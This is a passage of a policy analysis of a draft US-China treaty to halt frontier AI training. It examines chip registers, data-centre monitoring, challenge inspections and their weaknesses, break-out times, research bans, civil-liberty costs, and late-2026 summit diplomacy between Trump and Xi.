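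Foreign inspectors would also have to consider that the government itself might be hiding chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors check samples of sales records, since even a secret state project probably bought its chips through a supplier that kept accounts.

Data centres with more than 10,000 chips could usually stay where they are once engineers had installed cameras and seals. Owners of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to send them to a shared facility, but would still own them and could use them remotely. The American government might have to pay for this under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

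### New chips and chips in use

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. The rule for chip-making machines would be stricter, because a country could otherwise join the treaty, build factories and leave. The whole Executive Council would have to approve every sale of these machines, even between members. China could therefore block a Dutch sale of lithography machines to the United States, and the United States could block sales to China.

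A register shows where chips are but not what they are doing, so the draft also provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic and, as in Shavit's scheme, rerun some of the jobs owners had declared. They could also slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than answering customers' questions does, so slower connections would prevent training but still let the chips serve customers. Reinforcement learning may weaken this distinction. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

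Chips that report securely on their own activity would allow lighter supervision. The authors think these need another two to five years of development.

### Early stages that are only reporting

Scher and colleagues also describe six stages by which governments might reach such a treaty, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. Only the first two stages amount to reporting.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI development, and each government would begin tracking chips and make limited declarations of what it found. In the second, the two governments would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the hardware that runs them and the location and capacity of data centres. They would also notify each other before starting training runs above an agreed size. Neither stage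 would require anyone to stop training or admit inspectors. Negotiations on limits and trials of verification would begin in the third stage, and the limits would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely.

The United States would need new reporting rules to complete the second stage today, because it has no general requirement to report data centres on its territory.

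### Whether a limit of 16 chips is low enough

At 40 per cent of peak, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second:

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

The authors arrive at 7.3 days and two years by assuming 50 per cent of peak performance and the faster 8-bit format. Their caution is reasonable, because developers can train in that format and the draft counts those operations in full. By either calculation, the owner of 16 unregistered chips could pass the lower threshold within weeks but would need years to complete a banned run.

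That protection would not last if training kept becoming more efficient. Based on earlier research into language models, Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year:

| Years of further research | Compute that achieves what 10^24 FLOP does now | Time on 16 H100s | H100s that could do it in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 16 |
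| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 20 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 months | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 weeks | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 weeks | 0.2 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after about two and a half years governments would have to monitor every H100 to get the protection that a limit of 16 H100s gives now. If it only halves each year, they would reach that point after four years. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the authors consider unacceptable and perhaps impossible. Higher limits would have to fall at the same rate. After three years of threefold annual progress, about 300 H100s could achieve what takes 8,000 today.

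The draft is a year old. If the trend has continued since DeepSeek-V3 came out, a developer could now match that model with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of what the ban allows. Negotiators would probably want to lower the thresholds before signing.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of average progress. Inspectors might have no warning of another discovery like it. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, although the authors say restricting research is normally a bad idea. Progress might slow even without the ban, because researchers made many of the past improvements while they had access to ever larger clusters.

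### Break-out time and the case for counting first

Break-out time is how long a government would need to build a superintelligence after deciding to cheat on the treaty or leave it. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, so any figure is only an illustration. Suppose it took 10^27 FLOP. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over a million registered H100s would need about 29 days. A government that had secretly kept 10,000 H100s would need eight years. If the compute needed fell to a third each year, then after three years the first government would need about a day and the second about three and a half months.

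A register can do little to slow an open break-out, but it would show other governments which buildings to disable. The draft allows them to use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force. A member that wanted to leave legally would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its covered chips and chip-making machines, but nobody could make the United States or China do this peacefully. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the break-out time to a decade or more. The draft leaves this out because people would lose the use of existing AI.

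A register is much more useful against a secret break-out, because it limits how many chips anyone can hide. This is the main reason to start counting chips before governments agree on a halt. Monitoring of every site with more than 10,000 chips is meant to begin on the treaty's first day, so a list of those sites must already exist. The authors expect governments to be tracking all clusters above 1,000 H100s by then. They also think large secret government data centres probably do not exist yet. If they are right, a count made soon would be more complete than one made after armed forces had begun to build them.

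The treaty text itself does not require governments to have a register before they join. The training ban has no separate start date, so it would apply as soon as the treaty takes effect, while the register is due 120 days later. The draft therefore does not support the claim that monitoring must exist before governments sign anything. But if governments signed without preparing, the halt would begin with up to four months in which neither side could be sure that the other had stopped.

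### Inspections that either power could block

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a site it suspected. If the Executive Council approved, the government concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, though routine monitoring of declared sites would not count towards that limit.

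A thousand H100s fit into 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes. With 24 hours' warning of an inspection, an operator could take them away overnight in a few lorries, unless someone was already searching vehicles at the gate. The power supply and cooling equipment would be harder to remove, so inspectors would probably recognise an emptied data centre, but the operator could have copied the trained model elsewhere and erased the records. The United States and China would get more than 24 hours' warning, because they would hear of any inspection request when the Council discussed it.

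The limit of 20 inspections a year protects companies and armed forces from spying disguised as inspection, but it would be too low if intelligence about hidden data centres were vague. If 100 buildings seemed equally suspicious and one of them hid a data centre, 20 inspections would have a one-in-five chance of finding it that year.

The need for consensus is a more serious weakness, because China and the United States could each veto any inspection on their own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it.

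The draft partly makes up for this. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and each would continue to use its own satellites and spies. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If China vetoed an inspection, American officials would have reason to suspect a violation and might resume training. That prospect could deter cheating, but it also means that a dispute over one secret military building could end the treaty.

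### Hidden sites and scattered chips

Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. A hidden site with 10,000 could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than a hundred times the limit of 10^24. Intelligence alone could therefore make rivals confident only that they would detect runs of roughly that size. To enforce the limit against each other, rivals would also need sales and factory records that accounted for nearly every chip.

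Someone could also spread a training run over many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at mid-2025 prices. If they worked together as efficiently as a normal cluster, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days, though slow connections between sites would make the run take longer. This would be illegal under the draft, which treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are. But each group alone is too small to need declaring, so an owner could avoid declaring any of them by keeping the connection secret. To prevent this, the draft relies on the memory limit, a ban on research into such training, and "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales. It does not require every sale to be registered, because few chips are expected to remain outside the declared clusters. A register that covered every AI chip from the factory onwards would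 deal with the problem better.

Registers would do little against a method of building AI that needed far less compute. The authors concede that the treaty would not be robust to such a method and rely on the research ban to prevent its development. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A few researchers working on ordinary computers would be very hard to detect.

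### Civil liberties and lost benefits

Enforcing the research ban would intrude on people's lives far more than counting chips would. American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers and track where they worked, and nobody could teach or publish prohibited research. In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a First Amendment challenge. The government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An authoritarian government could also use its knowledge of every cluster and every researcher against its critics.

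The authors reply that superintelligence itself is the greater danger to freedom. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build it, which might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that narrow powers and supervision by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse. This is a good reply if superintelligence could arrive soon, but if it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance for years to prevent something that was not imminent. The chip register is easier to defend because it records machines and leaves out nearly everything private individuals own.

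A halt would also deprive people of any benefits that better general-purpose models could have brought to medicine, science and the economy. The draft would let people keep using existing models and develop specialised ones, which would reduce the loss but not remove it. The authors admit this, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is too high to accept. They cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but the respondents had no past cases to base their estimates on. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could reasonably reject the treaty and still want to know who is training the largest models.

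### Monitoring without a halt, or a shorter pause

Governments could build a register first and decide about a halt later. This would fit Belfield's plan for an agency and the request in July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter for a way to slow development if needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for a slower pace. Monitoring costs much less than a halt, and governments that disagree about the danger can still agree to collect information. If the evidence of danger became stronger, having a register would let them act faster.

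Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can tell when training is about to produce a dangerous model, so governments that wait for clear evidence may wait too long. If such a model already existed, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as prevent new training, which would be much harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much with building superintelligence. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives more reason to worry about what existing models can do, although breaking into a company's computers takes far less capability than building superintelligence.

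A short pause would need less surveillance than a halt lasting decades. If research made training three times as efficient each year, inspectors could prevent anyone from matching today's 10^26 FLOP training runs for one year by looking for clusters of about 2,700 H100s instead of 8,000, without restricting research. After ten years of unrestricted research, training would be about 59,000 times as efficient, and no register could cover every computer capable of matching those runs.

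The drawback of a short pause is that developers could restart with far more effective computing power than they had when they stopped. If the world's computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year during a two-year pause, and training methods improved threefold a year, developers would return with the equivalent of about 56 times as much computing power. The draft allows governments to limit chip production, which could prevent part of this increase.

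The authors accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough to make superintelligence safe. Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research. The authors reply that the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem, and that people may have no good reason to trust stronger ones. They propose preparing for a long halt that governments could end early.

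### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, but they did not agree to limit AI. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

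Trump ruled out going much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. With a larger lead, the United States would give up more by halting and be less willing to show China its data centres.

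On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of the technology, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Sharing testing methods does not require either side to say which models it is training or on how many chips.

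Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" AI regulation. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That promise concerns how armed forces use AI and would not affect training.

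The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would introduce "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, more of their chips would end up in the United States, where the monthly export reports do not apply.

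China has been more open to international rules. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set such rules, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. But China has not publicly offered to tell a rival where its chips are, which is much harder than supporting an organisation.

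A statement about human control would belong to the first of the MIRI plan's six stages, and a direct channel to the second. But the first stage also requires the US and Chinese governments to track chips and declare some of what they find, and neither has promised the other that it will. They will have another opportunity to make that promise at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the summit's main themes as simpler economic regulation, energy security and new technologies, so an agreement to exchange lists of data centres would be a surprise.
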